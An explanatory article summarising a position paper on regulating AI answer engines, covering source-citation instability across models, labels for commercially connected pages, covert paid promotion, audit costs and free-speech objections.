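In a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Wen, Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators should look at the finished answer as well as the pages it draws on. A shopper who reads a single recommendation can't see which other products the service considered. The researchers want contestability, meaning that people should be able to understand and challenge how a service chose its recommendations.

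Wen, Zhang and colleagues propose a "Why this answer" panel that links each claim to the passage behind it, and a button that shows evidence from a separate search. Critics reply that citations already let readers check an answer. Wen, Zhang and colleagues accept that citations help, but point out that they cover only the pages the service selected, so the owner of a shop that was left out can't learn why from them.

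The team asked seven models 30 questions in two wordings each to show how unstable source selection is. The wordings differed in 13% of their words on average, yet GPT-5.4 cited a different set of websites for 83% of the questions, and the three Gemini models did so for all of them. The team did not ask any question twice in the same wording for comparison. When Schulte and colleagues repeated identical questions, the answers shared only 32% to 43% of their sources, a difference of 0.57 to 0.68 on the team's measure. Most of the newer models the team tested scored between 0.59 and 0.70, so much of the apparent effect of wording could be chance. Gemini 3 Flash, at 0.87, is the clearest exception.

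On disclosure, the team wants services to add a label when a page that shaped an answer has an unambiguous sign of a commercial connection, such as an affiliate link or the code that websites use to mark sponsored links. Opponents object that labels will sometimes be wrong and may make readers distrust accurate information. The team's answer to the concern about errors is to limit labels to clear signs, and it suggests testing different wordings on users to address the concern about distrust.

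A more serious weakness is that only honest advertisers leave those signs. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pages are paid promotion and 20 of those carry the signs. After the service labels the 20, promotion still makes up 180 of the 980 unlabelled pages, or 18%, compared with 20% before. Readers may take a missing label to mean that a page is independent, which would reward vendors who hide the payment. The researchers recognise this incentive and also want services to demote sources they catch promoting covertly. Labelling probably does little good without demotion.

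Outside auditors would ask each service a fixed set of questions every day for two weeks, then weekly, and record what it cites. The paper's estimate of $50 to $300 covers 10,000 to 30,000 searches on most services, without written answers. By the paper's own figures, the same number of searches with answers from GPT-5.4 would cost $325 to $975. An auditor who asked 200 questions 50 times each, to allow for random variation, would need 10,000 queries a day, which would cost about $4,550 over two weeks on that service. A regulator or university could afford that, though results from the programming interface for developers may differ from what people see in the app.

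Auditors can find that a service cites certain companies unusually often, but to explain why, they would need to know which pages were eligible and how the service ranked them. Wen, Zhang and colleagues suggest supervised test environments, like the regulatory sandboxes in the EU AI Act, and summary reports that keep the details of ranking private. Vendors would study those details if they were public. The firm fined in Shenzhen was already probing AI systems for their selection criteria.

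Better filters could make some of this unnecessary by keeping fabricated material out of answers. But a filter for false claims would let through accurate promotion that somebody secretly paid for, which disclosure is meant to cover.

The hardest objection to answer is about who decides which sources and answers are good. In its comments on the FTC's proposal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that a language model can't be "accurate" as a whole, because many questions have no single correct output. EFF (2026) makes the same point about search engines. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the First Amendment protects AI companies' editorial choices to some degree. A government that could penalise "inaccurate" answers might use that power against answers it disliked.

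Disclosure rules avoid part of this problem if they depend on whether a post was paid for rather than whether it is true. Invoices can show that a mattress maker paid for a forum post, even though whether its mattress is the best on the market is a matter of opinion. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi therefore want clients and GEO vendors to keep records of what they published, where and when. A regulator with those records could identify paid posts without judging their content.
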